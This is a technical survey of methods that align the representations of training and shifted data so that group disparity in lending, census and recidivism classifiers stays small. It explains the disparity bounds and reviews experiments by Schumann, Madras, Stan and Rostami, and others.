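# Aligning representations of training and shifted data to limit group disparity

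## Group disparity, distribution shift and shared encoders

Group disparity is the difference between demographic groups in how often a predictive model gives a positive answer or makes an error. Lenders and employers who use such models can measure the disparity on past data and adjust the model until it is small, but it may not stay small on new data. For example, a lender's model might approve men and women at nearly the same rate among last year's applicants in one region. If the lender then uses the same model in another region, where applicants have different incomes and debts, the gap between the two approval rates may grow.

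Group disparity can change when a model is applied to a different real population. *Retiring Adult* (2021), which introduced a collection of prediction tasks drawn from US census surveys, tested a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The experimenters adjusted its decision thresholds so that racial groups in one state received positive predictions at equal rates, then ran it on the other 49 states. The disparity varied a good deal from state to state, and a model that met the criterion in its original state could violate it in others. Changes over time had less effect than changes in location, and a nationwide model that met the criterion on 2014 data still met it on data up to 2018. That stability may not hold within individual states, since Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, found that reusing a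 state's 2014 model on its 2018 data could widen the disparity.

A hiring simulation in *Causal Synthetic Data Generation in Recruitment* (2025) shows how a shift in one group's data can create disparity. Its ranking model scores candidates partly on whether their preferred working hours fit the job, and most of the jobs are full-time. When the simulated preferences of candidates who are not men move towards part-time work, the ranking increasingly favours men. A version of the model that gives working hours no weight remains balanced between the groups. Outside simulation, the causes are harder to separate. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found that fairness outcomes changed over five years of decisions, but those decisions passed through human analysts and employers as well as software. The model can also cause the shift itself. *FairSense* (2025)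 describes a lender that approves more applicants from one group to equalise approval rates, which starts a feedback loop that lowers the group's credit scores.

### Encoder, classifier and the two gaps

Many models have two parts, an encoder and a classifier. The encoder turns the input (a loan application, a chest X-ray) into a vector of numbers, called its embedding or representation. The classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 from that vector, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Because the classifier receives only the embedding, two people with the same embedding get the same score. If a developer can train the encoder to give new applicants the embeddings that similar past applicants had, the classifier's behaviour should carry over, including the small disparity it had before. Researchers call the training distribution the source domain and the different distribution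 on which they use the model the target domain.

Two measures of disparity recur. The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction. If a lender approves 45% of men and 40% of women, the gap is 0.05, regardless of who would have repaid. The equalized odds gap compares the groups' error rates among people with the same true label, once among those who would repay and once among those who would default, and combines the two differences. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) adds them, while other papers average them, which halves the number. Chen and colleagues sum over every ordered pair of groups, so with two groups their figures are twice the plain difference. Equal opportunity, a looser criterion, uses only one true label, and papers differ on which. Readers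 need to check these definitions before comparing gaps across papers.

Equalized odds divides people by both group and true label. All samples that share a group and a label, such as women who repaid, form a group-label cell. Two groups and two labels make four cells, and most of the theory concerns what happens inside each.

### How the data change

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a population whose economic situation changes over the years. More loan applicants may have low incomes, but an applicant with a given income and history is still as likely to repay. Chen and colleagues require this to hold within each group separately, which matters because a shift can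 affect one group but not another.

The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, can also change. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study the case where it changes differently across groups while the inputs within each cell keep their distribution. Their example is a hospital whose model dates from 2019 and whose patients, in one group only, have since become more prone to the disease. The two gaps then behave quite differently. Error rates condition on the true label, so a fixed model keeps its equalized odds gap exactly. The rate of positive predictions mixes the cells:

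positive rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan, and a lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would default. Both groups then have an approval rate of 45%. If the base rate, the share who would repay, falls to 30% in one group, that group's approval rate falls to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. The demographic parity gap rises from 0 to 0.14, while the equalized odds gap stays at 0. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a fixed model can satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates only if its true and false positive rates are equal, which makes it useless, or if the changes in the two groups offset each other in one exact proportion.

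Real shifts are usually mixtures, as Barrainkua and colleagues point out, and sometimes the relation between input and label changes too. A developer's options depend on the available data. Domain adaptation trains with some data from the target domain, perhaps without labels or group membership, while domain generalization trains with none. Domain generalization is common in the research. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists eleven methods that address only covariate shift, and only two of them use target data.

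### Three operations under one name

Papers use "alignment" to mean three different things. *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (Schumann, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes a picture that helps distinguish them. The source domain is shown as a disc of dots, where each dot is one person's embedding. The disc is divided into four quadrants, one for each combination of group and label. The target domain is a second disc, divided in the same way.

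Whole-population alignment matches the overall distribution of representations in the training and target data, ignoring group and label. In a lending model, the match can be perfect even if women who would repay in the target data have the same representations as men who would default in the training data. A small minority's representations can also be badly misaligned while hardly affecting the overall match. Cell-wise alignment instead matches each combination of group and label separately and gives them all equal weight. Doing this directly requires group membership and true labels for at least some target samples, which are often unavailable.

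Between-group matching needs data from only one distribution. It aligns the embeddings of women with those of men, for example, so that they no longer reveal the group. Barrainkua and colleagues observe that research on distribution shift seeks embeddings that are invariant across domains, while research on fairness seeks invariance across groups. The techniques look alike, and a method may use both, but achieving one kind of invariance does not imply achieving the other.

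Embeddings can be matched between groups in two ways, and Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, explain what each guarantees. If the groups' embeddings have the same distribution overall, the demographic parity gap is zero. If they have the same distribution within each true label, the equalized odds gap is zero. A useful model cannot have both when base rates differ between groups. Forcing the overall distributions to match then limits accuracy, because the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the error rates sum to at least 20 percentage points, and all of that error may fall on one group.

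In one set of their runs on Dutch census data, overall matching cut the demographic parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. It also lowered the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, from 0.90 to 0.71. Matching within each label kept the AUROC at 0.89 and reduced the equalized odds gap to 0.03. On a dataset of crime rates in US communities, however, matching within each label raised the equalized odds gap to 0.28, from 0.20 with no matching. When only the base rates change, matching within each label continues to hold, for the reason Asiaee and Aryan give, whereas overall matching generally does not.

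### Measuring and enforcing closeness

To train an encoder towards any of these matches, a developer needs a measure of the distance between two sets of embeddings and a way to reduce that distance.

Adversarial alignment measures the separation between domains or groups with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to predict from the embedding which one a sample came from. More accurate predictions indicate that their embeddings are further apart. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) trains the encoder and discriminator together using a gradient reversal layer, which leaves the embedding unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient in the backward pass. Each update therefore trains the discriminator to predict the domain or group better while training the encoder to make that prediction harder. The classifier's loss keeps the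 embedding useful for prediction.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the even mixture of the two. It averages the two resulting Kullback-Leibler divergences, which are a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. The divergence is zero when the distributions coincide and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they do not overlap. Theorists use it in error bounds, as in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). An ideal discriminator also measures it, because with equal numbers of examples from each distribution, the lowest average loss the discriminator can reach is log 2 minus the divergence. Distributions that do not overlap have a divergence of log 2 however far apart they are, so the encoder gets no training signal for moving them slightly closer. Shen, Qu and colleagues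 (2017) give this vanishing signal as their reason for preferring another measure in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*.

Shen and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance that samples must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every embedding shifts by 0.3 in the same direction, the distance is 0.3, whether or not the two distributions overlap. Calculating it for large sets of vectors takes a lot of computation, so they estimate it with a network called a critic. The critic assigns each embedding a number, and a penalty keeps that number from changing by more than one unit per unit of distance between embeddings. The critic is trained to make its average output on source samples exceed its average on target samples by as much as the penalty allows. This difference estimates the Wasserstein-1 distance,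 and the encoder is then trained to reduce it.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, needs no second network. It maps both sets of embeddings into a space defined by a kernel, a function that rates how similar two points are, and measures the distance between their averages in that space. A developer can add it directly to the training loss. *AdapFair* (2024) argues that the result depends on the choice of kernel and may not reflect distance in any intuitive sense.

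### From the source gap to the target gap

Why should closeness between domains limit disparity at all? The argument begins with a piece of arithmetic that needs no encoder. Fix one true label, say people who would repay. Let s₀ and s₁ be the mean predictions for the two groups at the source, and t₀ and t₁ the means at the target. Then

t₀ − t₁ = (s₀ − s₁) + (t₀ − s₀) + (s₁ − t₁)

since everything on the right cancels except t₀ and t₁. The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, which is the triangle inequality, and so

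|t₀ − t₁| ≤ |s₀ − s₁| + |t₀ − s₀| + |t₁ − s₁|

The target gap is at most the source gap plus each group's own change in mean prediction.

Suppose the lender's model approves 80% of the men who would repay and 78% of the women who would, a source gap of 0.02. In the target region, the figures are 79% and 60%. The men's rate has changed by 0.01 and the women's by 0.18, so the limit on the target gap is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.21. The actual gap is 0.19. The limit is higher because the men's rate fell, which narrowed the gap, but the inequality adds every change as if it widened the gap. If the men's rate had risen to 81% instead, the gap would have been exactly 0.21.

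Adding the same inequality for people who would default gives a limit on the equalized odds gap, with one change term for each of the four cells. Dropping the label and comparing whole groups gives the version for demographic parity. Schumann and colleagues published the first bound of this kind for error rates, and later bounds use the same step, including one for encoders that read graphs such as social networks. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) applies the demographic parity version without target data. It penalises a model when small changes to its weights could move either group's mean prediction by much, on the theory that such changes can stand in for an unknown shift. On a standard census income dataset with an artificial shift, the demographic parity gap was 0.4 percentage points, against 15.1 for an ordinary network, and accuracy fell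 from 82.1% to 78.8%. With a penalty on the source gap alone, the parity gap was 3.8 points. The terms for each group's own change therefore seem to matter in practice, although a competing adversarial method reduced the gap to 0.8 points without them.

### From embeddings to scores

Embeddings come in through one assumption about the classifier: its score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two embeddings. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, with constant L. Take one cell, and pair off its source embeddings with its target embeddings in any way at all. Within each pair the scores differ by at most L times the distance between the two points. Averaged over the pairs, the mean score of the cell therefore differs between domains by at most L times the average distance. This is true of every pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance, and that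 smallest average is the Wasserstein-1 distance by definition. So

change in a cell's mean score ≤ L × Wasserstein-1 distance between its source and target embeddings

By the triangle inequality, this means that, for a fixed true label, the target gap in mean scores is at most the source gap plus L times the sum of two distances, one for each group's cell. If the lender's four figures are mean scores, L is 0.5, and the embeddings have moved by 0.02 for men and 0.40 for women, the limit is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.23. This is a little looser than the previous limit because the women's mean score moved by less than the shift in their embeddings allowed.

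The idea predates the work on shifting data. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) proved that if a decision rule treats similar people similarly, in this Lipschitz sense, then its treatment of two populations differs by at most the Wasserstein-1 distance between them (there called earthmover distance). Its two populations were demographic groups, whereas here they are the same cell in two domains. Chen and colleagues give a general form in which disparity grows at most at a fixed rate with each group's measured shift. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines unfairness itself as a Lipschitz constant, the sensitivity of predictions to changes in the deployed population.

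The distances in the formula are between cells, so matching the population as a whole does not make them small. If, among women, those who would repay and those who would default are equally numerous and swap places in the embedding space between source and target, the Wasserstein-1 distance for the whole population is zero, although both cells have moved as far as they could. A perfect whole-population match is therefore compatible with any change in error rates that the classifier's slope permits. The distances can also only be interpreted together with L. An encoder that shrinks every embedding to a tenth of its size cuts the measured distance to a tenth, but the classifier must then be ten times as steep to give the same scores, so the limit does not change. Papers that report only how close the embeddings became omit L, the other factor in the limit.

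The bound also concerns mean scores, while lenders make yes-or-no decisions. Decisions jump from no to yes at the threshold, so no finite L applies to them. If every woman who would repay scores 0.51 at the source and 0.49 at the target, the mean score falls by only 0.02, but with a threshold of 0.50 the approval rate drops from 100% to zero. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) shows that the Wasserstein-1 distance between two sets of scores equals the absolute difference in their approval rates, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the example, the approval rates differ completely for thresholds between 0.49 and 0.51 and agree everywhere else, which averages to 0.02. Close embeddings therefore keep approval rates close at most thresholds, but not necessarily at the one the lender uses.

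For between-group matching, Madras and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding the gap with the success of the best possible adversary. That adversary can apply any yes-or-no rule to the embedding, so the bound also covers thresholded decisions. But it requires the two groups' embeddings to coincide almost point for point, since even a tiny uniform shift can let a perfect adversary tell them apart. The adversary in an actual training run is also never known to be the best possible.

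Finally, closeness between source and target embeddings is sufficient but not necessary for a small gap. If the approval rates among people who would repay fall from 80% and 78% to 60% and 58%, the model may well be worse, but the gap is still 0.02, even though the triangle inequality allows anything up to 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.42. A large distance between the embeddings therefore does not prove disparity. When a method reduces both the distance and the gap, the bound alone does not show whether reducing the distance caused the gap to shrink.

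## Census and recidivism data: equal error rates carried from one attribute to another

Two experiments that preceded the bound Schumann and colleagues published in 2019 appeared to contradict each other. Madras and colleagues trained an encoder to reduce disparity on one task and found that it also reduced disparity on others. Lan and Huan (2017), in *Discriminatory Transfer*, found that transferring a model to new data made its predictions more accurate but less equal between groups.

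Schumann and colleagues called the opposing results concerning and mistakenly wrote that both papers had results on Adult, a standard dataset from the 1994 US census. Madras and colleagues used Adult only in an experiment without transfer, and Lan and Huan did not use it at all. The two teams also transferred different things, so most of the contradiction disappears.

### New labels and new populations

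Madras and colleagues tested transfer on Heritage Health, which contains insurance claims and physician records for more than 60,000 patients, with patients above and below the age of 70 as the two groups. They trained an encoder against an adversary that was trained to predict the age group from the embedding and the patient's true label, which came from an index of mortality risk. The encoder also had to keep enough information to reconstruct the record, so that adversarial training would not remove details that later tasks might need. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its embeddings, with no fairness term, to predict ten new labels, each recording whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular condition.

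With the encoder, the equalized odds gap averaged 0.16 over the ten conditions, compared with 0.26 for classifiers trained directly on the records. The paper's text gives the average improvement as about 20%, but the gaps it lists imply about 40%. The encoder had the smallest gap of the five models in seven conditions. When the adversary received only the classifier's predictions and the true label, the average gap was 0.25, so the benefit seems to have come from constraining the embedding itself.

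Lan and Huan kept the label and changed the population. Their data described 1,994 US communities, and the task was to predict which ones had high crime rates. They divided the communities in two, for example by median income, and fitted a linear model to one part. They then used its weights w′ to help find weights w for the other part, by minimising

average squared error on the new data + λ × ‖w − w′‖²

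A larger λ pulls the new model closer to the old one. Disparity was measured as the ratio between the true positive rates for majority African American communities and for the rest, which is 1 when the rates are equal. In the income split, raising λ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² improved accuracy but moved the ratio away from 1. Three other splits and joint training of the two models showed the same pattern.

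None of this training included a fairness term, and the old model was very unequal, with a ratio of 0.29. Lan and Huan also tried an old model with a ratio of 0.98, but its accuracy was only 61%, compared with 80% for the unequal one. Disparity still grew at first as λ increased, then shrank while accuracy kept improving. They did not establish the cause, but conjectured that the pull towards the old weights may rule out some fair models.

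The survey by Barrainkua and colleagues separates transfer to new tasks from transfer to new distributions. Madras and colleagues tested new tasks on the same patient population. Lan and Huan tested a new distribution, although the survey lists their result under new tasks. An encoder that hides age can help with new labels even if a linear model without such a constraint becomes less equal in new communities. Neither paper gave a condition under which a small gap between groups in the source data guarantees a small gap in the target data.

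### A separate divergence for each group

Schumann and colleagues supplied such a condition for equal opportunity, which they measured by false positives. On Adult, this gap is the difference between the shares of low-income men and low-income women whom the model wrongly predicts to earn more than $50,000. Their first theorem rests on the triangle inequality explained earlier. With probability at least 1 − δ,

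target gap ≤ source gap + ½D₀ + ½D₁ + 8√((2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ₀ + λ₁

D₀ and D₁ measure the divergence between source and target among the true negatives of each group. Any two classifiers of the permitted kind, such as two straight-line boundaries, disagree on some share of these people, and that share may differ between source and target. D₀ is twice the largest difference that any pair can produce in its group. Half of D₀ is 0 if every pair disagrees on the same share in both domains, and 1 if some pair disagrees on everyone in one domain and no one in the other. Because the divergence is defined on yes-or-no classifiers, the theorem covers actual decisions as well as mean scores.

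The square-root term allows for error in estimating the divergences from m samples per cell. It grows with v, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that the permitted classifiers can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, v is 3. With 1,000 samples per cell and 95% confidence, the term is then about 1.8, and since a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take more than half a million samples per cell. Neural networks have a far larger v, so Schumann and colleagues also give a version that instead uses the classifiers' ability to fit random labels. The theorem is more useful for identifying which distances matter than for calculating a bound.

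The last two terms, λ₀ and λ₁, add up the errors that a single reference classifier makes on each group's negative examples in both domains. Both can be zero, because a classifier that always predicts negative makes no errors on these examples. The second theorem extends the bound to equalized odds by adding the divergences and errors for positive examples, and it doubles the square-root term. A constant prediction can no longer make every error term zero, and Schumann and colleagues conclude that some classifier must do well on all four combinations of group and true label in both domains.

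That last condition comes from their proof's use of the reference classifier. Applying the triangle inequality directly to the error rates in each cell gives a bound without λ.

### How whole-population matching neglects a minority

The bound weights each group equally, whereas whole-population matching weights each person equally and so gives small groups little weight. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the data, and its embeddings all move by one unit between source and target while everyone else's stay the same. The average movement across the population is 0.05, so the pooled Wasserstein-1 distance is at most 0.05, but the minority's own distance is 1. If the classifier's score can change by up to 0.5 per unit of distance, the minority's mean score can change by as much as 0.5, while the whole population's mean can change by at most 0.025.

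Suppose the majority's embeddings coincide across domains and the minority's do not overlap at all. The best discriminator then identifies the domain of every minority sample and guesses for everyone else. With equal numbers of source and target samples, its accuracy is 52.5%, which is so close to 50% that a developer could easily conclude that the domains were aligned.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Knowledge Transfer* (2026), which concerns recommender systems, shows that the distance between a group's source and target embeddings is at most the pooled distance between the domains plus the group's distance from the pooled distribution within each domain. Whole-population matching aims to reduce only the pooled distance between the domains.

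Imbalance can also make an adversary that compares groups within one domain miss a difference between them. Madras and colleagues construct a one-bit embedding that is 0 for 97% of the majority and 60% of a minority that makes up 5% of the population. An adversary trained with standard cross-entropy loss predicts "majority" for everyone, because even among people with the value 1, the majority is larger (3% of the population against 2%). Its predictions therefore show no difference between the groups, although the shares with the value 0 differ by 37 percentage points. Madras and colleagues avoid this by averaging the adversary's loss within each group before summing across groups.

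Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Domain Adaptation Targeting Heterogeneous and Imbalanced Subgroups* that most domain adaptation methods still treat the target population as homogeneous, which can worsen unfairness when its subgroups differ in size.

### A training loss built from the bound

Schumann and colleagues turned the bound into a training objective for a developer who has plenty of source data and a little target data, with true labels and group membership in both. The objective is the sum of the ordinary prediction loss on both domains, a fairness term that compares groups, and a transfer term that compares domains. The fairness and transfer terms each have an adjustable weight.

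| Part of the bound | Adversarial loss | Loss in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Source gap | An adversary tries to tell the groups apart among source true negatives | MMD between the two groups' predictions among source true negatives |
| D₀ and D₁ | Two discriminators, one per group, try to tell source from target among true negatives | One MMD between source and target predictions, over the true negatives of both groups together |
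| Sample-size term, λ₀ and λ₁ | No counterpart | No counterpart |

They used the MMD loss because they found it more stable than adversarial training, but it merges the two divergences into one comparison, which brings back some of the danger of pooling. To address this, they balanced the samples so that both groups count equally. Balancing prevents a large group from dominating a small one, but the groups' changes can still cancel out. Suppose the false positive rate is 10% for both groups at the source, and 5% and 15% at the target. In a balanced sample the pooled rate is 10% in both domains, so the distributions of yes-or-no predictions match exactly despite a gap of 0.10 between the groups at the target. The full method therefore depends on a further fairness term, computed on the target samples, that penalises this gap directly.

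### Artificial data with a shifted minority

Before trying the method on real records, Schumann and colleagues tested the bound on artificial points in a plane, 900 from a majority and 100 from a minority. Each group formed two Gaussian clouds, with positives above negatives. The researchers trained linear classifiers on this source data. In the target data, the majority stayed in place, while the minority's negatives moved up and its positives moved down by varying amounts. The gap in false positive rates between the groups was small when the minority's clouds did not move. When those clouds changed places completely, the classifier labeled almost none of the majority's negatives as positive, but nearly 100% of the minority's.

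The calculated limit was close to the observed gap when the minority's negatives had moved only a little, but it must be loose halfway through the swap. If the boundary is horizontal and midway between the source clouds, the minority's negatives are then centred on it, and about half of them receive positive predictions. But a linear rule can already separate their new position from their old one with about 95% accuracy, so ½D₀ is at least 0.9. Schumann and colleagues also left the square-root term out of the comparison because, they said, it is small for large samples. With at most 100 minority samples per cell, it would be above 4.7 at 95% confidence.

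### Results on Adult and COMPAS

The experiments on real records used Adult and COMPAS, a dataset on more than 10,000 criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. COMPAS is named after a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending, and the label was the tool's score, not whether the person reoffended. A false positive here therefore means the network predicted high risk for someone the tool had scored as low risk.

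The source and target data differed in the sensitive attribute. The source groups were men and women and the target groups were white and non-white people, or the reverse. The source fairness term used 1,000 samples from each group, and the target terms used between 50 and 1,000. The network had a single hidden layer of 256 units. The figures below are gaps in the false positive rate between the target groups, averaged over 30 runs.

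| Dataset and direction | Target samples per group | Source fairness term only | Target fairness term only | Both fairness terms | Both, plus transfer term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race to gender | 50 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Adult, race to gender | 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Adult, gender to race | 50 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Adult, gender to race | 100 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
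| Adult, gender to race | 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| COMPAS, race to gender | 50 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| COMPAS, race to gender | 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
| COMPAS, gender to race | 50 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS, gender to race | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

Across all sample sizes, the full method gave the smallest gap in 13 of 16 comparisons. Its most striking result on Adult was a drop in the gap from 0.061 to 0.008 with only 50 target samples per group. The two fairness terms alone account for most of that drop, reducing the gap to 0.020, and the transfer term, which matches the domains, accounts for the remaining 0.012. On COMPAS, from race to gender, the transfer term accounts for most of the improvement.

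The results for transfer from gender to race on Adult are much less convincing. The full method's gap was 0.020 with 50 target samples per group, 0.040 with 100, 0.025 with 500 and 0.031 with 1,000. At 100 samples, it was slightly worse than the 0.038 from the source term alone. More data should not double the gap, so differences of one or two percentage points in this series are probably noise, as the standard deviations of 0.016 to 0.024 also suggest. With 1,000 target samples, fairness training without the transfer term did slightly better than the full method in both directions on Adult, but the transfer term still helped on COMPAS.

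All of these figures are the smallest gaps reached on the target. Choosing the best of several noisy results favours lucky ones, and a developer would need enough labelled target data to measure the gap before making the same choice. Accuracy, which Schumann and colleagues plot separately, also plays no part in this choice, and a model that never makes a positive prediction has a gap of zero because it has no false positives in either group.

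They also found that a fairness term for gender narrowed the gap between racial groups on Adult without any transfer term. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) suggests that such gains are unreliable. In its experiments, applying a fairness method to one attribute often reduced fairness for an attribute the method had not considered. This happened less often when the two attributes were more positively correlated. One of the methods balances the training data by a single attribute, which can make the data less balanced by another.

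The MMD loss compared predictions, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about aligning embeddings. Matching predictions is a reasonable way to control the gap for the classifier being trained, since that gap depends only on its predictions, but it does not control the gap for a new classifier on the same encoder. In the Heritage Health experiment, the adversary given only predictions hardly reduced disparity on new labels.

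The shift was also unusual. Source and target came from the same dataset and differed only in the attribute used to divide people into groups, so matching the whole populations would have had almost nothing to correct. The theorem permits such a change because it compares cells and requires no assumption about why they differ, but it does not determine whether women in the source should correspond to white or to non-white people in the target. Schumann and colleagues did not test a change of place or time on real data.

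## Unlabelled new data: matching whole populations, and changes in outcome rates

Schumann and colleagues' training method needs true labels for at least some people in the target domain. A lender that enters a new region receives applications right away, but it may take years to learn who repays. Stan and Rostami (2023), in *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift*, designed a method to use before those outcomes are known. It starts with a model that already treats two groups alike on labelled source data, then updates it using target data that record each person's group but not the outcome. Without target labels, the method cannot match each combination of group and label separately, so it matches the whole source population with the whole target population.

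### Five training steps

Besides the encoder and the classifier, the method has a group predictor, a small network that tries to tell a person's group from the embedding. Three of the training steps use only source data:

1. Train the encoder and classifier together to predict the true labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and train the group predictor.
3. Freeze the group predictor and change the encoder so that the predictor does worse.

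The other two bring in the target:

4. Change the encoder to reduce the distance between source and target embeddings.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the target data.

Training runs for 45,000 iterations. The first third uses only step 1, the second third adds steps 2 and 3, and the last third uses all five steps.

Step 4 uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which takes less computation than the ordinary one. For points on a line, the Wasserstein distance is easy to calculate by sorting both sets of numbers, pairing them in order, and averaging the differences. If three source samples lie at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 and three target samples at 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, the distance is (0.1 + 0 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.13. The sliced version projects all the embeddings onto a line in a random direction, calculates this distance, and averages the results over many such lines.

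The sliced distance can be much smaller than the Wasserstein-1 distance that appears in the limit on the target gap. Stan and Rostami's embeddings have 20 dimensions. If every embedding moved by one unit in the same direction, the Wasserstein-1 distance would be 1, but the sliced distance would average only about 0.18 because most random lines would run nearly at right angles to the movement. The sliced distance works as a training signal, but a developer cannot put it into the earlier formula to calculate how large the disparity might become.

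### Results on three datasets

Stan and Rostami tested the method on Adult, on COMPAS with reoffending within two years as the label, and on German Credit, which classifies 1,000 applicants as good or bad credit risks. The groups in all three were men and women. To create a shift, they divided each dataset by other attributes, such as race and schooling. The table compares an ordinary model, trained only to predict source labels, with the adapted one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on actual positives and on actual negatives, so a model that predicts the same label for everyone scores 0.50. The true positive gap is the difference between men and women in the share of actual positives that the model correctly identifies.

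| Source → target | Target size | Share of positive labels | Balanced accuracy, ordinary → adapted | Demographic parity gap, ordinary → adapted | True positive gap, ordinary → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: white, over 12 years of schooling → non-white, under 12 years | 5,393 | 47% → 9% | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.34 → 0.01 | 0.53 → 0.05 |
| Adult: white, over 30 → non-white, under 40 | 2,219 | 34% → 3% | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.19 |
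| Adult: under 70, over 12 years of schooling → over 70, under 12 years | 778 | 48% → 11% | 0.59 → 0.52 | 0.90 → 0.01 | 0.92 → 0.06 |
| COMPAS: under 45, fewer than 3 prior convictions → over 45, more than 3 | 1,096 | 42% → 33% | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.27 → 0.05 |
| COMPAS: under 45, white, prior convictions → over 45, non-white, none | 96 | 53% → 26% | 0.49 → 0.65 | 0.33 → 0.15 | 0.56 → 0.17 |
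| COMPAS: as above, and misdemeanour → felony | 50 | 49% → 32% | 0.57 → 0.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| German Credit: employed up to 4 years → longer | 427 | 34% → 24% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.09 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| German Credit: as above, and credit up to date → unpaid | 196 | 39% → 16% | 0.58 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.01 |
| German Credit: employment as above, and delayed or paid credit → critical account | 159 | 38% → 13% | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.35 → 0.01 | 0.35 → 0.02 |

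The demographic parity gap fell to 0.02 or less in seven of the nine splits. Methods that enforce fairness only on the source data did worse under shift. One of them, exponentiated gradient reduction, had a parity gap of 0.02 on a random split of COMPAS but 0.27 on the second shifted split.

Several of the adapted models, however, have a balanced accuracy of only 0.52 or 0.53, which is barely better than chance. A model that hardly distinguishes between people will usually have small gaps. On random splits, where the data don't shift, the same method reached 0.70 on Adult and 0.65 on COMPAS. In the last COMPAS split, the gap of 1.00 means the model gave a positive prediction to everyone of one sex and nobody of the other.

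The figures are averages over seven runs, with no measure of spread, and some are based on very few people. In the second Adult split, only about 20 women in the target earn more than $50,000, so the true positive gap of 0.19 could easily be noise. The parity gaps are also somewhat optimistic, because Stan and Rostami chose among trained models partly by the parity gap on the test data. They also dropped runs in which the model predicted the same label for everyone. The true positive gap is a better guide because it needs labels, so they could not select on it directly.

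Most of the improvement seems to come from the fairness steps, which use the target's group membership, rather than from matching the domains. On the first COMPAS split, removing the matching step (step 4) changed the parity gap from 0.00 to 0.01, the true positive gap from 0.05 to 0.08 and the balanced accuracy from 0.53 to 0.50. On the second, both gaps stayed the same and the accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.64. When Stan and Rostami kept step 4 and removed the fairness steps instead, the parity gaps were 0.29 and 0.44, no better than the ordinary model's. The training curves for Adult are slightly more favourable to matching, since the target parity gap tended to be larger without it.

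### Aligning domains to infer group membership

Sometimes the developer instead knows the target's outcomes but not its groups. US rules, for example, restrict lenders from asking applicants about race or sex. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation*, assume that the source data include group membership and the target data include true labels but not group membership. Their method, FairDA, uses alignment to fill in the missing groups.

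FairDA has two encoders. The first learns to predict group membership from the source data, while a discriminator pushes it to give both domains similar embeddings. The developer then uses it to predict each person's group in the target data. The second encoder and its classifier learn from the target labels, against an adversary that tries to recover the predicted group from the embedding. Because the label classifier is trained on target labels, it doesn't have to transfer between domains.

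Liang and colleagues ran six tests, on COMPAS, Adult, online comments and photographs of celebrities. The first used people under 24 in COMPAS as the source and older people as the target, with sex as the group. The demographic parity gap fell from 0.128 with an ordinary model to 0.050 with their method, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.137 to 0.042. Accuracy fell from 67.7% to 66.1%. With race as the group, the parity gap fell from 0.141 to 0.085, but accuracy dropped by more than six percentage points. In the other four tests, the parity gap shrank by about a fifth. In each Adult test, other methods that also had no data on group membership did slightly better on one of the two gaps.

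Removing the domain discriminator in the first test raised the parity gap from 0.050 to 0.062, a rise smaller than the standard deviation of 0.014. The true positive gap rose from 0.042 to 0.077, much more than its spread of about 0.008. So alignment helped with the true positive gap, although training against the guessed groups had already reduced both gaps considerably.

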